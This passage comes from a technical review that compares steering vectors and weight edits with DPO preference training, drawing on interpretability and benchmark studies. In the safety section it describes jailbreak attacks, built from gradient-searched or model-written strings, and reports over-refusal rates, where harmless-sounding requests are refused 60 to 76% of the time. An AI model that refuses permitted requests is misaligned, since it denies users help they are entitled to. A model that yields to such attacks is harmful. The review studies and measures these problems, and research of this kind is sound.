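Raina and colleagues tested whether the shifts line up by training LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two broad collections of human preferences, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH. They recorded the final hidden state on each held-out prompt before and after training, and averaged the differences into a vector they call v\*. For most prompts, the shift had a cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.96 with v\*. They also applied SVD to all the shifts, and the second singular value was usually less than a tenth of the first, for both LLaMA-2-7B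 and a model they call Mistral-1.3B. In LLaMA, the single direction dominated mainly in layers 22 to 30, near the top of the network.

These figures show a strong correlation but leave room for other changes. A shift with a cosine of 0.94 has about 12% of its squared length outside the shared direction. Because the second singular value is small, the rest is unlikely to lie along one other direction, as it does in the example of politeness and refusal. It must be spread thinly over at least a dozen other directions, perhaps many more, and nobody knows whether their contribution matters.

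The paper also tests moving hidden states along the direction. Adding a multiple of v to the base model's hidden state improved the model's alignment score, as judged by a language model, and made its answers less toxic. At higher strengths, the answers drifted away from what the user had asked. Subtracting v\* from the DPO model's hidden state made the model steadily worse, and at full strength it behaved almost like the base model.

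The subtraction test is less independent than it seems, because it mostly confirms that the shifts are alike. If every shift is close to v\*, subtracting v\* gives back almost exactly the base model's final hidden state, which alone determines the next-token probabilities. The addition test is more informative, but it shows only that adding v improves on the base model, not that it matches DPO. Also, v is the difference between two stored vectors, whereas v\* is an average of measured shifts. The paper's conclusion treats v and v\* as the same vector, but its cosines involve only v\*.

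Raina and colleagues summarise the shift on a prompt x as α(x) v\*, where α(x) is a number that varies with the prompt. A steering vector has the same strength on every prompt. If DPO produces a much larger shift on some prompts than on others, then the network has learned to adjust the size of the shift to the prompt, and v\* alone doesn't capture that. This matters for data like HH, where the better answer is sometimes a refusal and sometimes help. A fixed vector at the last layer makes "I cannot" more likely relative to any other opening by the same factor for every request.

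The study shows that a direction correlates closely with DPO's effect and reproduces part of the behaviour. The experiments measured hidden states and answers, so the claim about belief goes further than the evidence.

### How DPO reduces toxic text

An older line of research looked inside the network for the parts that DPO changes. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO stops GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B from producing insults and obscenities. They concentrated on the feed-forward block in each layer, which contains thousands of neurons. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation is

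m = σ(k · x)

where x is the incoming hidden state, k is the neuron's key vector and σ is a function that turns negative numbers into values close to zero. The neuron then adds m times its value vector, a fixed vector of its own, to the residual stream.

To find the neurons responsible for toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the final hidden states. The classifier's weights give a direction for toxicity, and they picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to it. Several of these vectors strongly promoted swear words or insults. They then trained the models with DPO on up to 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one they had made toxic.

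DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. DPO instead changed the hidden state that reached those neurons. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key vector (1, 0) and the incoming state is (2, 1). Their inner product is 2, so the neuron is active. If training shifts the state by (−3, 0), the product becomes −1 and the neuron contributes almost nothing, even though its weights are the same.

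Even in this first study, DPO worked differently in two models. In GPT-2, the shift was fairly consistent across prompts and came from tiny changes to a great many neurons in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues didn't find this pattern in Llama 2, whose neurons have an extra component, called a gate, that can block their output. In that model, DPO reduced the toxic neurons' activations through both the gates and the other component of the activations.

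Since the toxic neurons were still there, Lee and colleagues tried to switch them back on. Multiplying seven key vectors by ten returned GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.458. In Llama 2, the better of two similar methods raised the score from 0.138 to 0.244, just under halfway back to the original 0.359. This supports the view that DPO leaves unwanted abilities in place. It doesn't prove that DPO works mainly by silencing those neurons, because multiplying a neuron's key vector by ten could make a model toxic however DPO had reduced the toxicity.

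Later measurements showed that silencing toxic neurons explains only a small part of the effect. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the original study's first author, Andrew Lee, gives a lower share. The researchers trained four models with DPO, then set the activations of chosen neurons in the original models to their average values after DPO. Doing this for the 256 most toxic neurons achieved between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction.

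DPO had shifted activations throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons added less toxicity after training and the others added more, so the final reduction was the small difference between two large opposing effects. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that added less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. The table gives toxicity scores after several interventions.

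| Intervention | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Post-DPO activations for 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Post-DPO activations for all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Subtracting one toxicity direction | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
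| Changing 55% of activations by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

Subtracting one direction from the last layer achieved 70% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 63% in Llama, 94% in Gemma and 50% in Mistral. These shares depend on the strength of the edit, which Yang and colleagues limited to protect the quality of the text. They found the direction with their own classifier rather than from DPO's shifts, so the result doesn't show that DPO itself uses it.

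The last row of the table shows an edit designed to imitate DPO. It lowers the activations of neurons that push towards toxicity by 1% and raises those of neurons that push away from it by 1%, with the signs reversed for negative activations. The edit requires a toxicity direction but not preference pairs or access to the DPO model. It did as well as DPO with Llama and better with the other three models. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real ones, with overlap scores 6% to 11% below DPO's.

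An edit can therefore match a change that involves nearly every neuron. Even when a change is distributed across many neurons, their contributions can add up to a simple shift in the hidden state, as they did in GPT-2. This edit adjusts each neuron by a percentage of its current activation, so the total shift varies with the prompt and is not a fixed vector.

The experiments also involve an easy case, because toxic text is full of recognisable words and an automatic classifier did the scoring. Even for toxicity, one direction may be too few. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity into three directions in GPT-2, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along some directions and away from it along others.

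### Layers and weights

An edit would be easier to design if preference training acted mainly on one layer. In *Alignment is Localized* (2025), Chaudhury, an independent researcher, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. He replaced the base model's hidden states with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, and measured how much the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers grew. The middle layers had the largest effect. He also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from how far apart the two models' states were in each of the 16 layers. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient.

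The coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, so a larger difference there went with a smaller gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment happens at that layer. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and the differences in neighbouring layers are probably correlated. With only 80 pairs, LASSO could easily have selected layer 8 by chance.

Chaudhury also reports that four directions are enough. He reduced the tuned model's states at layer 9 to their four main components, put them into the base model and got an effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. But these are the main components of the states, not of the difference between the two models, so they needn't have anything to do with alignment. The size of the effect is also suspicious, because four numbers can hold very little of what a text says. The gap adds up log-probabilities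 over whole answers, so a replacement that makes all text less probable could widen it simply because the preferred answer is shorter. The paper also gives two figures for how much of the variance the four components capture, about 15% in the text and 98.6% in a table.

The comparison also can't isolate preference training, because the figures label the tuned model DPO but the paper describes it as the product of supervised fine-tuning. At most, the experiment shows that the states in the middle layers carry much of the difference between a base model and an assistant. Raina and colleagues instead found their single direction near the top of the network, and Yang and colleagues found that toxicity fell most in the later layers, though this may be partly because they had trained their classifier on the last layer.

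According to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), DPO left about 76% of the weights unchanged in Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and 88% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Even so, nearly 2 billion weights changed in the smaller model.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the changes have nearly the highest possible rank, averaging 99.8% of the maximum for Tulu 3 8B. The rank of a change to a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move the matrix's output. DPO could still move the hidden states mostly along one direction, because rank counts a direction even if the change along it is minute, and many small scattered changes will almost always have a high rank. The finding does show that DPO's weight updates, unlike LoRA's, are not literally low-rank.

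Describing DPO as a single push along one vector also fails to predict what happens in long training runs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after prolonged DPO, the probability of the preferred answer falls along with that of the rejected one. The loss can still improve because it depends only on the gap between the two, but probability is moving to answers that no labeler compared. The paper attributes the fall to influences that accumulate across examples and training passes, which a derivation from a single pair leaves out.

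### The trace of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a single subject seems to leave a nearly constant shift in a model's hidden states. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned only on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer states at each of the first five tokens.

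The average differences revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added the difference from a model trained to love cats, its joke about a barista and a physicist became a line about "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent that saw such results and could send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but not the results.

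Minder and colleagues also tested whether the shift affected the models' predictions. In three models, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. The shift therefore contributes to what the models learned, and the researchers think it is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always favouring text about cake. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably, though one of the models then learned the false facts less well.

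They warn against extending the result to broad training. When they applied the same method to models with ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace. They conclude that narrowly trained models may be a poor guide to what happens inside an assistant.

Their warning also applies to the toxicity experiments. Every DPO pair in those studies contrasted ordinary text with toxic text, so the consistent shift in GPT-2 may owe as much to the uniform data as to DPO. The warning is harder to reconcile with the result of Raina and colleagues, who found nearly parallel shifts after DPO on varied human preferences. However, Raina and colleagues measured the final layer on held-out prompts after DPO alone, while the other group measured the middle layer on the opening words of web pages after all of a model's chat training. After DPO, a model could show a strong common shift on the prompts people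 send to assistants and almost none on a random web page. The shift would then depend on the input, and adding the same vector everywhere would not reproduce it faithfully.

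## How edits compare with preference training in quality and cost

An edit could give answers as good as those from preference training without reproducing what that training does inside a model. Most of the evidence so far comes from the people who invented the editing methods, who also chose the models, baselines and steering strengths. Tests by other researchers are less favourable to steering vectors, but most of them don't include preference training.

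### AxBench

The largest of these tests measures how well a method can work a given concept into a model's answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that expressed it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers. Each method then had to bring the concept into replies to everyday requests. A language-model judge gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

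S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A vector that makes the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignore the question therefore scores zero. The table gives each model's average over the two layers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
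| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not run |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering vector from mean differences | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The ordinary steering vector did badly, even though the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept. Wu and colleagues conclude that representation steering is far behind prompting and fine-tuning. But they count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it is a learned representation edit that doesn't change the model's original weights. LoReFT beat LoRA on both models and full fine-tuning on the smaller one. Some of the same researchers invented LoReFT, so their test of it is not independent. Still, the results count against fixed vectors computed from averages much more than against edits in general.

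The same mean-difference directions scored 0.942 at distinguishing text that expressed a concept from text that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier scored 0.940 on that test, but its direction got a steering score of only 0.10. A direction can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly and be nearly useless for producing it, which is a good reason to distrust arguments for an edit that rest on how well a direction separates good answers from bad.

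The success of prompting is less relevant to whether preference training can be replaced. Both Gemma models had already been trained to follow instructions, which is why an instruction to mention a concept works. On newer base models, URIAL's prompts fell well short of the developers' alignment training.

Later work improved the edits. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that the edits did poorly because their training used only examples of what to write. An earlier attempt to train steering vectors on preferences had kept DPO's frozen reference copy, which discourages large departures from the original model. The new method, RePS, drops the reference and trains the edit to widen this gap:

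gap = (β / n₁) · log p(y₁) − (1 / n₂) · log p(y₂)

Here y₁ is the answer with the concept, y₂ is the ordinary answer, and n₁ and n₂ are their lengths in tokens. The weight β is the original model's log-probability for y₂ minus its log-probability for y₁, with a minimum of 1. Training therefore pushes hardest toward the answers that the original model was least likely to give. For example, if the log-probabilities of y₁ and y₂ are −50 and −20, β is 30. A second term trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer when the edit removes the direction instead of adding it.

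On Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS did better than earlier methods of training edits and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. When the task was to keep a concept out of the answers, users could override a prompt with their own text, but the edit resisted the same attacks. Training without a reference model suits odd requests, such as mentioning a bridge in a programming answer. It may suit preference training less well, because there the penalty for moving away from the starting model protects the rest of the model's behaviour.

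Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break hidden states into thousands of features without using labels, have also improved on their weak early results. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that these features come close to AxBench's LoRA score when labelled examples guide the choice of feature. Much of the original weakness therefore came from how features were chosen, but using labels to choose them gives up the advantage of not needing labels.

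### Inputs on which steering backfires

AxBench reports averages, which can hide many inputs on which an edit does harm. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested mean-difference vectors on two aligned models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, opinions and attitudes to risk. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the unwanted option from its score for the wanted one at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to how this gap changed with strength. The line's slope measures how well the vector works on that question, and a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the wanted answer.

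Every dataset had a wide spread of slopes, and in several datasets nearly half the slopes were negative. Some of the spread came from irrelevant details, such as whether the wanted option was labeled "A" or "B". The vector worked better with "B" on one dataset and with "A" on another. The researchers had balanced the labels in the data they used to compute the vectors, so balancing doesn't guarantee a vector free of such effects.

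Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for example by adding a system message that encouraged the behaviour while the user discouraged it. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but less strongly, and a few failed. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for replacing preference training with edits, since edits are meant to produce behaviour the model doesn't already show.

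Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause, using Llama-2-7b-chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. They computed vectors from 250 examples with seven styles of prompt, some with instructions and some with worked examples. All seven styles helped on average, and none was clearly best. But steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

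Steering was more likely to succeed when the individual differences between good and bad examples pointed the same way as their average. In the two-dimensional example that introduced steering vectors, the pairs differed by (4, −1) and (0, 3), and the vector was (2, 1). Their cosines with the vector are 0.76 and 0.45, so the second pair fits it poorly. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets with higher cosines. La Cava and Tagarelli inferred such agreement for preferences about maths answers from the angle between good and bad states, but Braun and colleagues measured it directly. A developer could also measure it directly before spending money on tuning.

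*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple an operation for behaviours that no single direction captures. If so, collecting more examples won't help, because the vector is an average that soon stops changing as examples are added. Vectors for the same behaviour varied widely when computed from 5 to 30 examples. With 200 or more, they were almost identical, but steering was still unreliable.

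These results are limited because both groups measured the scores of single answer tokens, not whole replies. An edit can push those scores in the wrong direction without changing which option the model picks. The groups also used overlapping datasets and had a 2023 model in common. Neither group tested edits that depend on the hidden state, such as LoReFT, which might be more reliable. Nor did they measure how often DPO makes individual answers worse, which it surely sometimes does.

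### Side effects on fluency, ability and safety

In AxBench, every increase in steering strength lowered the score for following instructions, for every method with an adjustable strength. At the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, stronger steering eventually made even the concept less visible. Making a vector stronger, the obvious response to a weak effect, can therefore make the output worse.

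The pattern is the same for safety. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-70b-chat towards refusing harmful requests, which they disguised with two attacks. One attack optimises a string of characters by gradient search, and the other, which is stronger, trains a language model to write the string. The table's ability score is the average accuracy on commonsense questions, school maths and questions about code.

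| Steering strength | Attacks refused | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |

Moderate steering raised safety by 12 points and lowered ability by less than 4. Stronger steering reduced ability steeply, and at the highest strength the model did worse on both measures than with no steering. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to show steering at its best, but a developer who set the strength too high would face the same losses.

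Steering a model to refuse more attacks can also make it refuse more harmless requests. The smaller Llama-2-7b-chat refused 49.9% of the attacks before steering and 80.1% with the vector at a strength of 1.5. Its refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, already far too common at 60.1%, rose to 76.0%. Counting only refused attacks would miss this increase.

An edit meant to change one ability can harm or improve another. La Cava and Tagarelli's vector for coding lowered the maths scores of the two smallest Llama models, from 34% to 31% and from 62% to 57%, but raised those of the three larger models by two to four points.

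### What a judge's preference can show

Win rates pose a problem specific to the argument for edits, because they can't show whether alignment is mostly style when the judge rewards style. Suppose a developer edits a base model only so that it greets the user, numbers its points and closes with a friendly summary. The edited model is nearly aligned only if alignment is mostly style, but such a judge will give it a high win rate either way.

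Language-model judges seem to reward style heavily. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with GPT-4's answer to the same question. They had judges rate several models' answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, as well as overall. The correlation of each rating with the overall score, averaged over four judges, was as follows:

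| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that style decides the verdict, since a judge that prefers an answer overall may rate it higher on every criterion. The researchers therefore altered the best-scoring model's answers and had them judged again. Reversing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Shortening the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

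The comparison is a little uneven, because one false statement leaves the rest of an answer intact, while sarcasm affects all of it. But a short answer with the right facts is surely better than a long one with an important fact reversed, and the judge scored the long one higher. An edit that only made answers longer and more polite could therefore raise a model's score considerably. Feuer and colleagues suspect that something similar had happened in training, because the judge ranked an 8-billion-parameter model with wordy, blandly polite answers above GPT-4.

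Human votes are a somewhat better guide than the judge. Across eight leading models, the judge's ranking on Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of questions that mostly have known answers. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.65. HELM and LiveBench had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few for the exact numbers to be reliable.

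Tests with known answers, such as GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, avoid most of the problem. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 such benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 items. Refusal rates also avoid most of the problem, but only if the model is tested on harmless requests too.

These tests can't measure tact or good judgement, which people also express in preference data. They can also reward style by accident, as when a base model scores almost zero in maths because it doesn't put its answers in the required format. It helps to include a model with only its style changed, for instance by URIAL's prompt or a small dataset like LIMA's. If an edited model can't beat that one on tests with known answers, its high win rate probably reflects style.

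### Moving the edit into the weights

Steer2Edit uses a steering vector, which takes little compute to extract, but is designed to avoid the side effects of steering and the need to intervene during generation. It uses the vector to select individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks and individual attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. It then changes their weights once, without gradient training.

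Each part has a weight matrix W that turns its input h into an output Wh, which the model adds to the residual stream. The method computes a steering vector v for each layer and type of block, and changes each matrix by

W ← W + λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, where k = Wᵀv

and the hats mean that the vectors have length one. For an input h, this adds λ(k̂ · h) v̂ to the output. The inner product k · h equals v · Wh, which is how far the part's own output already points along v. The edit therefore adds nothing when the part contributes nothing along v, and a lot when it contributes a lot. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount every time.

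The number λ sets how strongly to change each part. It depends on g, the cosine between v and the part's output for its average input:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / c

where t and c come from settings that the developer tunes. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a part with g = 0.6 gets λ = 1.33, so the edit strengthens its contribution. A part with g = −0.4 mostly works against the wanted behaviour, and λ = −0.67 weakens it. A part with g = 0.1 falls below the threshold and stays as it was. The result resembles the edit that Yang and colleagues used to imitate DPO, which scaled thousands of small contributions up or down according to whether they helped.

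At equal ability scores, Sun and colleagues report average gains over the best steering method of 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness, along with reasoning that was 12.2% shorter. These figures do not measure gains over training. The table compares several edited models with the originals.

| Model | Measure | Score before | Score after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
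| Llama-2-7b-chat | Attacks refused | 49.9% | 88.2% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | Attacks refused | 66.6% | 97.0% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attacks refused | 73.9% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | True answers preferred | 40.3% | 53.1% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

The safety gains are large, and Llama-2-7b-chat's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 60.1% to 66.4%. But the larger Llama 2 model's accuracy on school maths fell from 48.3% to 26.9%, a loss few developers would accept. The newer Qwen model lost almost nothing, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the model.

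The paper also compares Steer2Edit with supervised fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more but damaged their usefulness, and a rank-one LoRA adapter had little effect. However, the fine-tuning data contained only examples of the wanted behaviour, which for safety meant refusals, and a model trained only on refusals will learn to refuse too much. The steering vectors behind Steer2Edit used both those refusals and helpful answers to harmless questions, so fine-tuning on both sets would have been a fairer baseline. The paper did not test DPO.

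The edits also differed by task. Safety and truthfulness depended mostly on a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning required changes to many neurons across many layers. Steering at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning, which is further evidence that one kind of edit won't reproduce every effect of training.

### The full cost

The usual claim that edits need few resources covers only the step that finds the edit. A developer also has to obtain preference data, choose settings, run any extra computation at each token and test the result. The table compares a steering vector and an edit guided by a value function, as in RE-Control, with one DPO run using a LoRA adapter.

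| Cost | Steering vector | Value-guided edit | DPO with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Often 100 to 250 examples | Enough to train a reward model | Often many thousands of pairs |
| Finding the change | One pass over each answer | Writing and scoring answers, then training a small network | Repeated forward and backward passes |
| Settings to tune | Layer and strength | Size and number of steps | Learning rate, β and adapter rank |
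| Extra work per token | One vector addition | Repeated gradient steps | None once merged |

The vector's biggest saving comes from using less data, but DPO can also run on 100 pairs. When La Cava and Tagarelli gave both methods the same pairs, the edit took about four and a half minutes less than DPO with Llama-3.2-3B. A developer with hundreds of thousands of pairs would save far more time by making the edit with only 100, but would then need evidence that it works as well as DPO trained on the full set.

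If editing saves only minutes over preference training, tuning the edit can easily use up that time. AxBench tries 14 strengths on five requests each, which makes 70 replies per concept before the final test. Steer2Edit's first search covers 125 combinations of settings, but it uses 20 short prompts to weed out the ones that break the model, and the paper reports that the whole search takes minutes. Choosing a layer takes less work, because Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was nearly the same for every behaviour, so a developer could choose it once for each model. DPO also has settings to tune, and each trial requires another training run.

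A plain steering vector adds negligible computation, since adding 4,096 numbers at each token is less than a millionth of the arithmetic that a 7-billion-parameter model already does. Sun and colleagues object that fast serving software is built for a fixed computation and doesn't easily allow changes to hidden states. But a constant vector has the same effect as a bias term on the layer's last weight matrix, so a developer whose software supports biases can store it in the model. Steer2Edit's advantage over a steering vector is therefore more in the quality of the result than in how efficiently it runs.

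Value-guided edits take extra time whenever the model answers prompts, and this time adds up. RE-Control added 15 minutes to the time Vicuna took to answer one set of test prompts. If a DPO run took ten hours on the same machine, the time added by the edit would exceed the training time after 40 such sets. A popular assistant would answer that many prompts quickly.

Edits look best when a developer needs many variants of one model. A merged LoRA adapter adds no work at generation, but merging is impractical when customers need different adapters, and Wu and colleagues note in the RePS paper that swapping adapters during use slows generation. A thousand customers could each have their own steering vector at very little expense. The saving from an edit matters much less for a general-purpose assistant with one set of preferences, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the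 expense over every answer.

Papers on edits discuss the cost of testing less than any other cost. Any new version of a model needs testing, but when a vector backfires on a third of inputs, comparing averages is not enough. The developer has to check each behaviour separately, under different prompts, and check whether the edit has made the model worse in other ways.

### What a fair comparison would need

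A test of whether an edit can replace preference training should meet these conditions.

1. All methods start from the same base model, with the same brief supervised fine-tuning or with none.
2. The edit and DPO use the same preference pairs, in several amounts from about 100 up to the full dataset.
3. Each method gets the same budget for tuning, on data that plays no part in the final test.
4. The comparison includes a model with only its style changed.
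5. The main results come from tests with known answers. They include attacks and harmless requests that sound dangerous, and they give the share of inputs on which each method makes the model worse.
6. Some prompts come from subjects and system messages that the preference data didn't cover.
7. Afterwards, all the models train further on the same harmless data and take the tests again.

In the last step, the developer should test both the old edit and a new one computed from the saved pairs. Recomputing a steering vector takes seconds, so an edit that stops working after an update might still be practical. The developer should also have the option to repeat the DPO training, with the cost added to the DPO total.

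Existing studies meet some of these conditions.

| Study | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| La Cava and Tagarelli | DPO on the same pairs, tests with known answers | Base models, more than 100 pairs |
| Ashrafi and colleagues | DPO with a LoRA adapter | Main results that don't depend on judges or reward models |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | Prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning on shared data | Preference training, tests with known answers |
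| Tan and colleagues | Changed prompts, results for each input | A trained model for comparison |
| Sun and colleagues | Attacks, harmless requests, tests with known answers | DPO, base models |

The first study comes closest, but its results suggest that the edit's advantage may shrink in larger models. On HumanEval, the steering vector beat DPO by 23.1% in relative terms with Llama-3.2-1B but by only 2.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, although the gain was still 21% with Mistral-7B, which is similar in size.

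The largest gap in the evidence is whether the effects of each method persist through further training. Herbster and colleagues showed that a direction for honesty still worked after the model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, but they did not compare it with a DPO model. None of the studies in the table trained an edited model and a DPO model further on the same harmless data and then tested both again.
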